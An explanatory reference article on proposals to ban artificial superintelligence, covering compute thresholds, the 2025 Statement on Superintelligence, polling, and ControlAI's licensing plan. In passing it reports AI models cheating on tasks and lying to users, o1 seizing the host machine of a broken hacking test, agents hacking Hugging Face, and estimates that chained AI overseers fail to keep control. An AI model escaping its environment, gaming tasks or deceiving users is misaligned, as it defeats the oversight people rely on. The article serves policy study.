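# Plans to prohibit superintelligence in stages, and the research they depend on

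## What the plans try to stop, and the ideas they share

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would substantially outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, including AI research. Nobody had built one by December 2026, though several leading companies say they are trying to. Since 2023 a few nonprofits, chiefly the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have published plans to stop these companies. The plans would make it illegal to build ASI anywhere, for years or decades, and would lift the ban only once people know how to build it safely. Most AI policy instead involves developers testing their systems and reporting the results.

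Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at the level of a human expert, would probably come before artificial superintelligence (ASI). In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, takes the letters to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and reserves the name for systems with high levels of all three. A chess program is intelligent but not general, and a chatbot that waits for each instruction lacks autonomy. MIRI's researchers want to halt development before AGI arrives. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI that could do AI research might lead to ASI in months or a few years.

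### Why a ban and not a licence

Governments usually deal with dangerous technology by licensing it. For example, an aviation regulator sets a standard, inspects aircraft against it and grounds those that fail. Scher and colleagues accept that "bans are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies". They make an exception for ASI because nobody, in a company or a government, knows how to give such a system a set of values and confirm that it holds them, so a regulator would have no standard to inspect against.

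The difficulty comes from how developers make AI. They use an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system scores well on its training tasks, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Researchers can pick out some features inside the trained system, but they cannot set its goals by hand or say with confidence how it will act in situations unlike its training. ControlAI's staff add in the introduction to *A Narrow Path* that developers also cannot predict how intelligent an advanced system will be.

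As evidence, Scher and colleagues point to failures on easier problems. Users can still trick leading models into producing what their developers forbid, and some models cheat on tasks or lie to users despite their developers' efforts. These failures are a fair reason to doubt that the harder problem is nearly solved, but they do not show that it is unsolvable, and the MIRI researchers do not claim that they do. Some developers share part of the doubt. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cites "our uncertainties about alignment" (getting AI to do what people want) as a reason to avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan argues for pacing development, not prohibiting it.

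Regulators of aircraft and drugs learn from accidents. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive and learn from even an AI-assisted war or a wave of mass unemployment. But if an AI permanently took control, nobody could correct the mistake. Aguirre similarly argues that if people wait, nearly everyone can still enjoy the benefits later, whereas a failed attempt cannot be undone.

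The strength of this argument depends on how likely extinction is. Scher and colleagues hold that even a 10% chance would justify a halt, since nuclear regulators guard against accidents hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if someone builds AI that beats humans at every task. A majority put it lower, and nobody has a track record in forecasting such events. A halt would also do harm if superintelligence would have cured diseases sooner. Aguirre replies that more limited AI could deliver many of the same cures, though probably more slowly.

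MIRI and Aguirre would both still have concerns about superintelligence if alignment were solved, because it would obey whoever controlled it. Scher and colleagues expect that, on the present course, this would be between one and ten people.

The plans' backers also don't trust companies to stop themselves. In *Taking control*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2023), criticizes "responsible scaling policies", in which a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities as it makes them more powerful. Miotti objects that such policies treat a model as safe until a test shows otherwise, when nobody has a complete list of dangers to test for. Miotti would put the burden of proof on the developer, as regulators of other high-risk industries do.

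### How much computing it takes

Developers build a large AI model in two steps. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, developers improve it, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Kaplan explains that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or do a job.

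All of this uses computation, or "compute". The total is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. Aguirre estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take one H100 more than 600 years at full speed.

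A reasonable benchmark for the compute used to train a frontier model at the end of 2026 is 10^26 FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed to Anthropic's disclosure that most of its models released in 2026 used no more than that, including post-training, and often considerably less. (Another user replied that since the disclosure covers only "most" models, the largest may have used more.) A single H100 running at top speed would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand of them at half that speed would take under eight months. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for sixteen, those chips would cost over $300 million, excluding the building and electricity.

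Running a model takes far less computing power than training one. By Aguirre's rough estimate, 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, which one to ten H100s can supply, is enough for a GPT-4-class model to handle text as fast as a person does. Newer models that reason at length before they answer need much more, but still far less than training requires. This difference is the main reason the plans concentrate on training. Scher and colleagues point out that once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to police its use, which would require far more invasive controls.

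### Why compute is the usual handle

An AI model needs data, algorithms and chips. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects that fill warehouses and draw a lot of power. Aguirre compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

Very few companies can produce advanced AI chips. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of the machines that etch the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the chips, using designs from Nvidia and a few other companies, such as AMD and Google. A rule that bound these firms would cover almost every new AI chip in the world.

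Regulators can also act on compute early, because a developer has to decide how much to use before training starts, while abilities can be tested only once a model exists. Regulators increasingly use training compute to identify models that deserve scrutiny, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and the EU's AI Act uses 10^25. These thresholds were set to trigger extra duties, but the plans would prohibit developers from crossing a similar one.

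The earliest advocates of compute limits acknowledged a weakness in the method, which is that compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. As algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models without exceeding a fixed limit.

AI chips are also made in fewer places than they are used. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, from May 2026, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so an inspector who watched only those five would probably miss most of it.

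### From a six-month pause to a standing ban

The first proposal to reach a wide public was more modest. On 22 March 2023, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on labs and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Fortune (2023) reported that the more than 1,100 early signatories included Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and by September the Future of Life Institute (2023) counted over 30,000. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute stressed that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on products already on sale.

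No leading lab paused. The letter called for a "verifiable" pause without explaining how anyone would verify it. It also listed longer-term requests, including regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, independent audits and liability for harm. Most of these requests reappear in the later plans.

By the autumn the proposals went much further. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) wanted one international institution to be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would have cloud-computing companies block any other training run above a set size (they suggest 10^24 FLOP). MAGIC's researchers would first try to build provably safe systems no more capable than existing ones, and would move on to more capable systems only if they succeeded. The three authors admit that they have little empirical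 evidence for such safer designs, and they leave aside whether governments would agree to the scheme.

In November 2023 Miotti and Akash Wasil published a draft treaty to go with it. States would prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, whether civilian or military, and would regulate those above 10^21. They would meet in Geneva every year to review the limits, and rehearse emergency shutdowns. The treaty would take effect once two states had ratified it, and any party could leave on six months' notice. By Aguirre's figure, GPT-4 was trained with about twenty times the 10^24 limit, so the treaty as drafted would have outlawed a product already on the market. MIRI's later draft avoids this by letting people keep using existing models.

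Aguirre's first essay on the subject, *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, also dates from 2023. It proposed caps on training and on the speed of inference. It also proposed that chips in large clusters should need regular permission from a remote "custodian" to keep computing, so that withholding permission would shut them down.

The plans covered in the rest of this reference grew out of these. ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024, and Aguirre expanded the earlier essay into *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025. MIRI issued a research agenda in 2025 and its draft treaty that November. The Statement on Superintelligence, a short public call for a prohibition, came out in autumn 2025. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals from many other groups before recommending a conditional treaty of its own.

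A more recent plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, stops short of prohibition. Six authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released it in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it would stretch the arrival of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Rodriguez and Cox summarise it as a verified deal between the United States and China under which superintelligence arrives in 2040.

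The prohibitionists agree on capping training compute but not on where to put the cap.

| Training compute | Time on 1,000 H100s at full speed | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | under 3 hours | Scher and colleagues: approval and monitoring begin |
| 10^24 FLOP | 12 days | Prohibited by Scher and colleagues and by the Miotti–Wasil treaty; suggested limit outside MAGIC |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4 months | EU AI Act; an example in Aguirre's 2023 essay |
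| 10^26 FLOP | 3 years | 2023 US order; upper bound for most Claude models of 2026 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 32 years | US pause in Keep the Future Human |

The units do not match exactly, because Miotti and Wasil count 32-bit operations and Aguirre counts 16-bit ones, which are less work for a chip. The highest ban threshold is a thousand times the lowest. Under a ban at 10^27 FLOP, companies could continue at roughly their present scale, while a ban at 10^24 would prevent them from repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

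### Three stages, and the tools each one needs

ControlAI sets out the order of events most clearly. In Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path*, countries pass laws strong enough to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1 they set up international institutions, so that rivalry between states or a rogue project does not undo those laws. In Phase 2 scientists work out how to measure intelligence and engineer AI that stays under human control. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI's programme for lobbying lawmakers, also puts national laws before a treaty. Aguirre would have the US government first ask companies to stop at the limit, while warning other countries that the pause may end if they do not follow.

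MIRI's researchers put less weight on the national step. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a US–Chinese agreement without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. Their plan therefore starts with international confidence-building and transparency measures. If those estimates are even roughly right, national laws can help prepare for an international ban but cannot replace it.

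The last stage has no fixed length. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a MIRI researcher explains that racing ahead of China might leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem. Scher and colleagues want to allow decades for this work. Before lifting the restrictions, they would look for a research field with years of success on alignment problems and settled agreement that its methods work on ASI. Miotti and Wasil would leave the decision to an international agency with "compelling evidence" of safety.

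Each stage also relies on tools that may not exist. For the national stage, Aguirre wants chips that can meter their own use. Keep the Future Human describes licences that expire after a set amount of computation, and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Aguirre wrote in a 2023 essay that the relevant chips already had the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues are less confident. They write that remote checking of chips is at an early stage, and that an owner could defeat it by refusing to update the chip's software. Until something better exists, they would send inspectors to the chips in person, so governments would first have to find the chips, including those sold long before any treaty.

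The research stage needs an accepted way to tell how capable an AI is and whether people can control it. ControlAI leaves the science of measuring intelligence to Phase 2, but its Phase 0 laws must already separate permitted systems from forbidden ones.

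## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence: a ban with two conditions for lifting it

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which at thirty words is the shortest of the plans. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only on two conditions. There must be a broad consensus among scientists that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the plan must have "strong public buy-in". An introductory note defines superintelligence in the usual way, but the statement sets no compute limit and names no enforcer.

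Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work behind today's AI, were among the first to sign. So were Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists the evangelical leader Walter Kim, Prince Harry and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a Future of Life Institute newsletter from later that autumn, reports that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed too, as did seven former members of Congress.

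The statement had more than 15,000 signatures on the first day and about 65,000 within weeks. The count then grew slowly, reaching 71,390 on the statement's website by July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. A separate list of the Future of Life Institute's open letters showed 134,015 in June 2026, with no explanation for the difference. Polls are better evidence of public opinion than either count, because people who sign a petition have chosen themselves.

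### What the polls found

The institute released the statement alongside a US survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm questioned 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, weighted their answers to match the population and put the margin of error at 2.2 points. Respondents read a short description of "superhuman AI", which said some researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They also read that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. Many were therefore giving an opinion on something they had just learned about.

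In the headline result, 64% of respondents wanted superhuman AI either not developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or never developed. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI and 12% opposed strong regulation.

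Nearly half of the 64% (30% of all respondents) thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, so only about a third of the sample chose the statement's conditional position. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, says that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95% includes everyone except the 5%, even the undecided and the roughly 11% who would leave development to normal business processes. A fairer summary is that opponents of building superhuman AI under current conditions outnumbered supporters by four to one, 64% to 16%.

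The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (February 2026) tested wording close to the statement's own. Of 1,004 likely voters, 69% agreed with a prohibition until there is scientific consensus and strong public support, and 9% disagreed, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. The rise from 64% does not show that support grew, because the second poll covered only likely voters and asked them to rate a principle. People tend to agree with principles put to them one at a time. In the 2025 survey, for example, AI and machine-learning workers favoured heavy regulation more than any other approach, yet 52% of them also supported unrestricted development.

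Polling independent of the statement has found similar attitudes, though on broader questions. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from March, found that a growing share of Americans see more harm than good in AI's effect on their daily lives and on education. More Americans were concerned about AI than excited by it.

### Whose consensus, and on what

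The first condition requires consensus that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, which is stricter than the February poll's question about consensus that it *can* be. Scientists might agree that a safe method exists but doubt that a particular company, hurrying to beat a rival, would follow it. In that case, the ban would stay in place under the statement's wording.

Its supporters also mean different things by "safely". Bengio wants AI systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Tegmark would accept a small, calculated risk, citing nuclear reactors, whose builders must show that they expect less than one meltdown in 10,000 years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, doubts that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for a very low risk. The same evidence could satisfy Tegmark but not Bengio,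 so somebody would have to choose a standard before asking scientists whether a system met it.

Climate science has the best-known procedure for establishing what scientists agree on. Two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its authors assess published studies rather than doing new research. Other experts and governments comment on the drafts, and government delegates approve the summary line by line. The authors define "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. In 2001 they judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. They first called human influence on the climate "unequivocal" in 2021.

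A panel on superintelligence would have a harder job than the IPCC, because climate scientists had more than a century of temperature records and nobody can observe a superintelligence before someone builds one. The IPCC's findings also have no automatic legal effect, since governments decide how to act on them. If a finding of consensus could end a ban, and ending it were worth trillions of dollars to some companies, those companies and their governments would fight over who sat on the panel.

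The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, is already a rough counterpart to the IPCC for AI. About a hundred experts, with advisers nominated by some thirty countries, review the evidence on general-purpose AI and record their disagreements. They do not make policy recommendations or certify systems. Bengio's signature on the statement might also make opponents of a ban reluctant to accept the group as a judge.

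The UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI might do it instead, as might an international AI regulator, which does not exist yet. In September 2026, the panel's members warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" after AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a test run by OpenAI (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). The following month, Hinton, Bengio and 400 scientists called for the regulator to be created (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

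Tegmark prefers the model of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In a November 2025 debate published by Shapira, in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark proposed that companies submit evidence of harms and benefits to independent experts who have no money at stake, and that those experts decide. The example was thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. (Tegmark told it as an American disaster. In fact the FDA had declined to approve the drug and nearly all the victims were born elsewhere, which makes it a better advertisement for the FDA.)

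An expert panel would produce an answer, while an undefined "broad consensus" might never produce one. But approval by a dozen appointed experts is easier to get than agreement across a field. The rule on conflicts of interest would also exclude most of the people who know the strongest models best, because they work for the companies that make them.

No one judging the condition could have found that it was met in 2026. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and that other leading figures backed the warning. Others put the danger far lower. Dean Ball, Tegmark's opponent in the debate, put the probability that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%,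 while Tegmark put the probability of losing control without regulation at over 90%. Under the statement, disagreement on that scale keeps the ban in force.

### What would count as buy-in

The second condition would let the public refuse a superintelligence even if every scientist thought it safe. The statement does not specify how the public would decide or whose agreement is needed. A poll, a referendum and a vote in a legislature could easily give different results. Both of the institute's polls covered only Americans, though a superintelligence built in California would affect everyone.

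The 2025 survey gives some idea of how far away buy-in is. If the 30% who answered "never" did not change their minds, support could not exceed 70%. The 67% who thought that someone would develop superintelligence were not necessarily consenting to it. However, international scientific organisations were respondents' first choice for who should decide on advanced AI, with national regulators close behind, so some respondents might follow the scientists if the first condition were met.

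The second condition is harder to satisfy because the coalition is broad and its members object to superintelligence for different reasons. According to Tegmark, Mullen signed because losing control of AI would be a national security threat, Bannon worried that American workers would end up living on handouts, and some religious leaders thought superintelligence was an affront to human dignity. A technical solution to the control problem would address Mullen's concern but not Bannon's, since a perfectly obedient superintelligence could still take everyone's job.

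Ball worries that a board that included unions and other interest groups might block a useful model because it displaced workers, even if every member thought it had no chance of taking over the world. Tegmark agreed that this could happen, and offered to start by requiring only that companies make a quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the US government. This would be easier to administer, but it is much narrower than what the signatories asked for.

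### The argument over brevity

The organisers kept the text short on purpose. According to the introductory note, the aim is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. A senator who privately favours a ban may keep quiet for fear of being alone, and a long list of respectable names reduces that fear. In the debate, Tegmark called the statement's vagueness "not a bug, but a feature". Tegmark pointed out elsewhere that campaigners against child labour did not first have to define "child" or "labour", and that experts worked out the details once enough people wanted a law.

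The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a precedent from 2023, called on the world in a single sentence to treat extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, but it proposed no policy. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of the same year did propose one, and Mowshowitz thinks it backfired because opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI. The 2025 statement falls between the two because it proposes a policy but no means of carrying it out.

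Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks this omission hides the real drawbacks of a ban. A ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence, and Ball expects any workable definition to also cover systems people want, such as a system that solves the great open problems in mathematics and writes better code than any human without being dangerous. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

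Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. It could list the harms society will not accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons, and require companies to show that their systems will not cause them. Ball replied that this was a licensing regime, not a ban, and that regulators rarely ask anyone to prove a negative. Aviation regulators, for instance, do not ask for proof that a plane will never crash. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, had already described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

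The difference may be small for now, because a licence that nobody can qualify for works as a ban. But Tegmark's version still has the problem of definition, because it would apply to systems that "plausible experts" think could cause harm, and somebody would have to decide which systems those are. One signatory made the opposite complaint to Ball's in a comment on Mowshowitz's post, arguing that a ban on superintelligence alone would come too late because a developer with AGI could turn it into superintelligence by adding hardware.

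Ball's other main objection is that the ban would prevent the research needed to lift it. Ball argues that researchers can learn whether a superintelligence is safe only by building at least large parts of one and testing it under constraint. If only an approved group may do that, the group has a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. Ball would rather the statement had said "never", since the "until proven safe" clause creates the problem. The fear is plausible, since Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed such a monopoly in 2023.

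The replies to this were weaker. The blogger Scott Alexander defended making statements of intent before detailed plans, and asked why even the outcome Ball described would be worse than doing nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed, was surprised that Ball objected to a clause probably meant as a concession to people like him, and agreed that the statement was not a detailed policy. Neither explained how scientists would gather the evidence. Mowshowitz argued that those who think superintelligence is many years off should expect the ban to change little in the meantime. That was a fair reply to Krishnan, who did not expect superintelligence soon, but it is less reassuring to anyone who shares Christiano's view of 2026. It is also not an adequate reply to Ball, who told Robert Wiblin that some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years.

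The critics are right that nobody can work out the downsides of a ban from a thirty-word statement. The signatories mostly concede this, and some have since published proposals detailed enough to assess and criticise. The month after the statement appeared, Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty as one version of what the prohibition "could look like in practice". In September 2026 Aguirre asked governments to require licences both before development and before release, to hold executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and to halt AI that improves itself.

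### The research the two conditions assume

Regulators would need a way to recognise superintelligence, or a system likely to become superintelligent, before anybody finished building it. The institute itself has used more than one definition. The introductory note sets the threshold at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release sets it at "most" of them, a lower threshold that would bring the ban into force earlier.

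Scientists would then need a method of control and reason to believe that it works on systems more capable than those they have tested. Tegmark described calculating, with three MIT students, how well people could control a superintelligence through a chain of AI overseers, each supervising a stronger one. In their most optimistic scenario, he said, control failed 92% of the time. Other methods may do better. But unless results from weaker systems reliably predict results from stronger ones, Ball's objection stands and the first condition can be met only by breaking the ban.

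To judge whether the second condition, strong public buy-in, has been met, pollsters would have to ask the same questions in many countries over several years and check how much the answers change once people have heard both sides at length. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute believed its survey was the first large one on public attitudes to developing AGI and superintelligence, and it encouraged independent researchers to run more.

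## ControlAI's A Narrow Path: national licences, then international bodies, then a science of intelligence

A year before the Statement on Superintelligence appeared, ControlAI had worked out many of the details it leaves open. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and co-authors, describes the laws and institutions that would enforce a ban. Its first phase, Safety, consists of national laws meant to hold for 20 years. The second, Stability, adds international bodies, and the third, Flourishing, develops the science of measuring and controlling AI.

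Miotti explained the choice of 20 years in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Miotti and his co-authors expected superintelligence within three to fifteen years if nobody intervened. A fixed period let them check whether all their measures together would hold for that long. They also allowed for governments being slow. Other AI development would continue, and Miotti expected it to automate most labour even without superintelligence.

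### The four prohibitions

ControlAI later summarised the national measures in a brief for lawmakers, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The brief contains four prohibitions, which apply even to models too small to need a licence.

The most important condition is that AI "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks". This threshold is lower than the one in the usual definition of superintelligence. The brief does not explain how a regulator would test whether an AI had crossed it. The corresponding condition in the 2024 plan was a limit on general intelligence, which governments would impose mainly by licensing large amounts of computation.

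ControlAI would also ban developing or deploying any AI without a safety case, meaning a robust argument that the system will not use certain dangerous capabilities. *A Narrow Path* calls a system without one "unbounded". Miotti compares the requirement to bridge building, where engineers calculate how much traffic a bridge will bear before they build it. Some AI systems already come close to meeting it, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold outputs only protein structures, so its developers can be confident that it will not hack a bank. For a general chatbot, Miotti suggests that a developer might leave all chemistry out of the training data and then show that the model had not picked the subject up elsewhere, though companies could use any other method that worked.

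Miotti's clearest examples are of systems that lack a dangerous ability. Leading general models have broad knowledge of science and programming, so their developers would often have to show that a model will never use a dangerous ability it has. That would require solving at least part of the alignment problem.

A third prohibition would require developers to stop AI from leaving its designated environment. The regulator could forbid even authorised access to outside systems if it thought the access too broad. Miotti gives an example from OpenAI's 2024 tests of its o1 model. Testers gave o1 a hacking exercise that, because of a fault, could not be solved as intended. The model gained control of the machine hosting the exercise, started a new environment there and used it to solve the problem. Miotti concedes that o1 got past only one layer of its confinement and never left the server, and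 that people dispute whether this was an escape. Under the plan, outside inspectors would settle such disputes. They would also have to decide how much access is safe for ordinary AI agents, which are useful largely because they can reach email, websites and company files.

The last prohibition is on AI that improves AI. *A Narrow Path* coins the term "found systems" for AI that developers obtain by mathematical optimisation instead of writing it by hand, so that the ban does not outlaw ordinary programming tools. A found system may not play "a major role" in developing another. For example, GPT-4 could not have given considerable help with GPT-5, but it could have transcribed the meetings at which engineers planned it. Courts would decide the cases in between. A reader pointed out in the LessWrong discussion of *A Narrow Path* that nearly all of today's useful AI systems, including ChatGPT,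 are found systems. *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) argues that the "major role" test will be either too strict to enforce or too weak to matter.

Miotti considers the bans on escape and on AI improving AI necessary for everything else in the plan, because a system that can do either could get around the other limits.

### The licences and the regulator

The brief combines these prohibitions with three licences.

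| Licence | Who needs it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP | Submit a detailed plan for reducing risks, with shutdown procedures |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s | Track the hardware and verify customers' identities |
| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | Show that any changes to the model comply with the safety rules |

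A data centre just under the limit of 10^17 FLOP/s has the computing power of about 100 H100 chips and would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10^25 FLOP. A developer therefore could not train a large model in a reasonable time at a single unlicensed site. But 100 H100s cost only about $3 million at 2025 prices, so the regulator would have to license many universities and medium-sized companies. The number of licensees would also grow quickly. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) cites a forecast that the world's AI computing power would increase tenfold in two years.

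ControlAI wants governments to turn their AI safety institutes, which mostly study and test models, into independent regulators. In a US version of the brief, it recommends an agency outside the Commerce Department. The president would nominate the agency's commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority of the commission's seats. Fees from AI companies could fund the agency, as drug companies' fees help pay for the Food and Drug Administration.

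An AI Safety Board within the regulator would set the thresholds and could lower them as algorithms improved. It could also order the shutdown of a model or an application. A Scientific Advisory Group would advise it. If a developer broke one of the prohibitions, the regulator could withdraw its licences, delete its AI systems and pursue it under criminal law. *A Narrow Path* also provides for dissolving a company and auctioning its assets in extreme cases.

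In an emergency, the authorities could call on the developer, the company supplying the computing power, or both to shut a model down. A reader on LessWrong worried that these companies would hesitate because a shutdown would cost them a lot of money, and suggested giving the off switch to the regulator and letting companies sue if it was used needlessly. The plan envisages chips with built-in controls, which might eventually make this possible. Neither arrangement would stop a copy of the model running on machines that the regulator did not know about.

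### What a firm would have to show

Suppose a firm wants to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. This is about one and a half times Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4 and less than a third of the 10^26 FLOP benchmark for today's frontier.

The firm first needs computing power, and might rent 10,000 H100s, which at half speed would finish the job in about ten weeks. Together, these chips have a hundred times the capacity that a data centre may operate without a licence, so their owner must hold a compute licence and check who the firm is. A data centre small enough to need no licence would take more than nine years.

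The firm then applies for a training licence, with a plan for reducing risks and for shutting the model down. It also needs its safety case at this point, because the prohibition covers development as well as deployment. This is likely to be the hardest step, since the model does not exist yet. "Scaling laws" predict how a model's average error falls as developers add computation and data, but Miotti points out that they do not predict how well the model will write code or persuade people. The firm could argue that earlier models of the same size had been safe, but better algorithms might make the new one much more capable.

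While training a new model, the firm can't give its older models any major role. Its engineers could let an AI assistant correct their typos. It is less clear whether an older model could grade the new model's answers, as many developers have AI do in post-training.

Once a model is finished, the firm must show that the model does not surpass human intelligence in general tasks and cannot break out of its environment. Miotti suggests giving models and remote workers, who do their jobs entirely through a computer, the same work and comparing them.

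If the model passes, other companies can apply to build on it. For example, a company making software for hospitals would need an application licence, and in the American version it would have to declare the purpose and sector. Approval would be automatic unless the company's changes made the model significantly more capable.

How strict the licensing would be depends on how strong a safety case the regulator requires. If it required as much certainty as engineers have about bridges, it would probably have to reject this model and every larger one, and the licence would amount to a ban on frontier AI. If it accepted a weaker argument, firms could keep building larger models, because the brief sets no upper limit on training compute. Only the prohibition on surpassing human intelligence would then prevent superintelligence, and it is the hardest of the four prohibitions to test.

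### The international bodies of Phase 1

A country that adopted these rules alone would hold back its own companies while foreign ones carried on. Phase 1 is meant to remove that disadvantage, and governments can start on it before they finish Phase 0. Panellist Robert Whitfield of the One World Trust made this point at a webinar, after an audience member worried that a few states or people might seize power in the meantime (Wood, 2024, *The Narrow Path*).

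An International AI Safety Commission would do for AI roughly what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. It would monitor stocks of AI chips and check that each member state had a licensing system and enforced the prohibitions. Member states would also monitor one another.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti said the plan would also limit the total computing power of any one data centre. The limit is meant to lengthen what arms-control experts call breakout time, the time a cheat would need to get from lawful activity to a forbidden result. For example, if the largest lawful data centre could run at 10^19 FLOP/s, its owner would need about three years to secretly complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP. Inspectors would have that long to notice, unless the owner smuggled in more chips or spread the work over several sites. Miotti thinks slow connections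 between sites would make spreading the work inefficient, and he would rely on sanctions to deter it.

An Executive Board modelled on the UN Security Council would make decisions. Major states and supranational organisations would have permanent seats and vetoes, and a council of members would elect the other board members by a two-thirds majority. One of Wood's questioners objected that a veto could prevent the board from enforcing the rules widely enough, and blamed the veto for the failure of the 1946 plans to put atomic energy under international control. Whitfield thought states would agree much faster if they kept their vetoes. He suggested one treaty now, enough for Phase 0, and a stronger one later. That may be the quickest way to get signatures, but until the second treaty came into force, a permanent member that broke the rules could veto action against itself.

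The other new body is the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), a joint laboratory with the security of a national defence project. It would do research too risky for private companies and, once it had shown the results to be safe, share them with member states. Unlike MAGIC, which Miotti proposed in 2023, GUARD would not enforce the rules, and licensed companies could continue to develop AI below GUARD's level.

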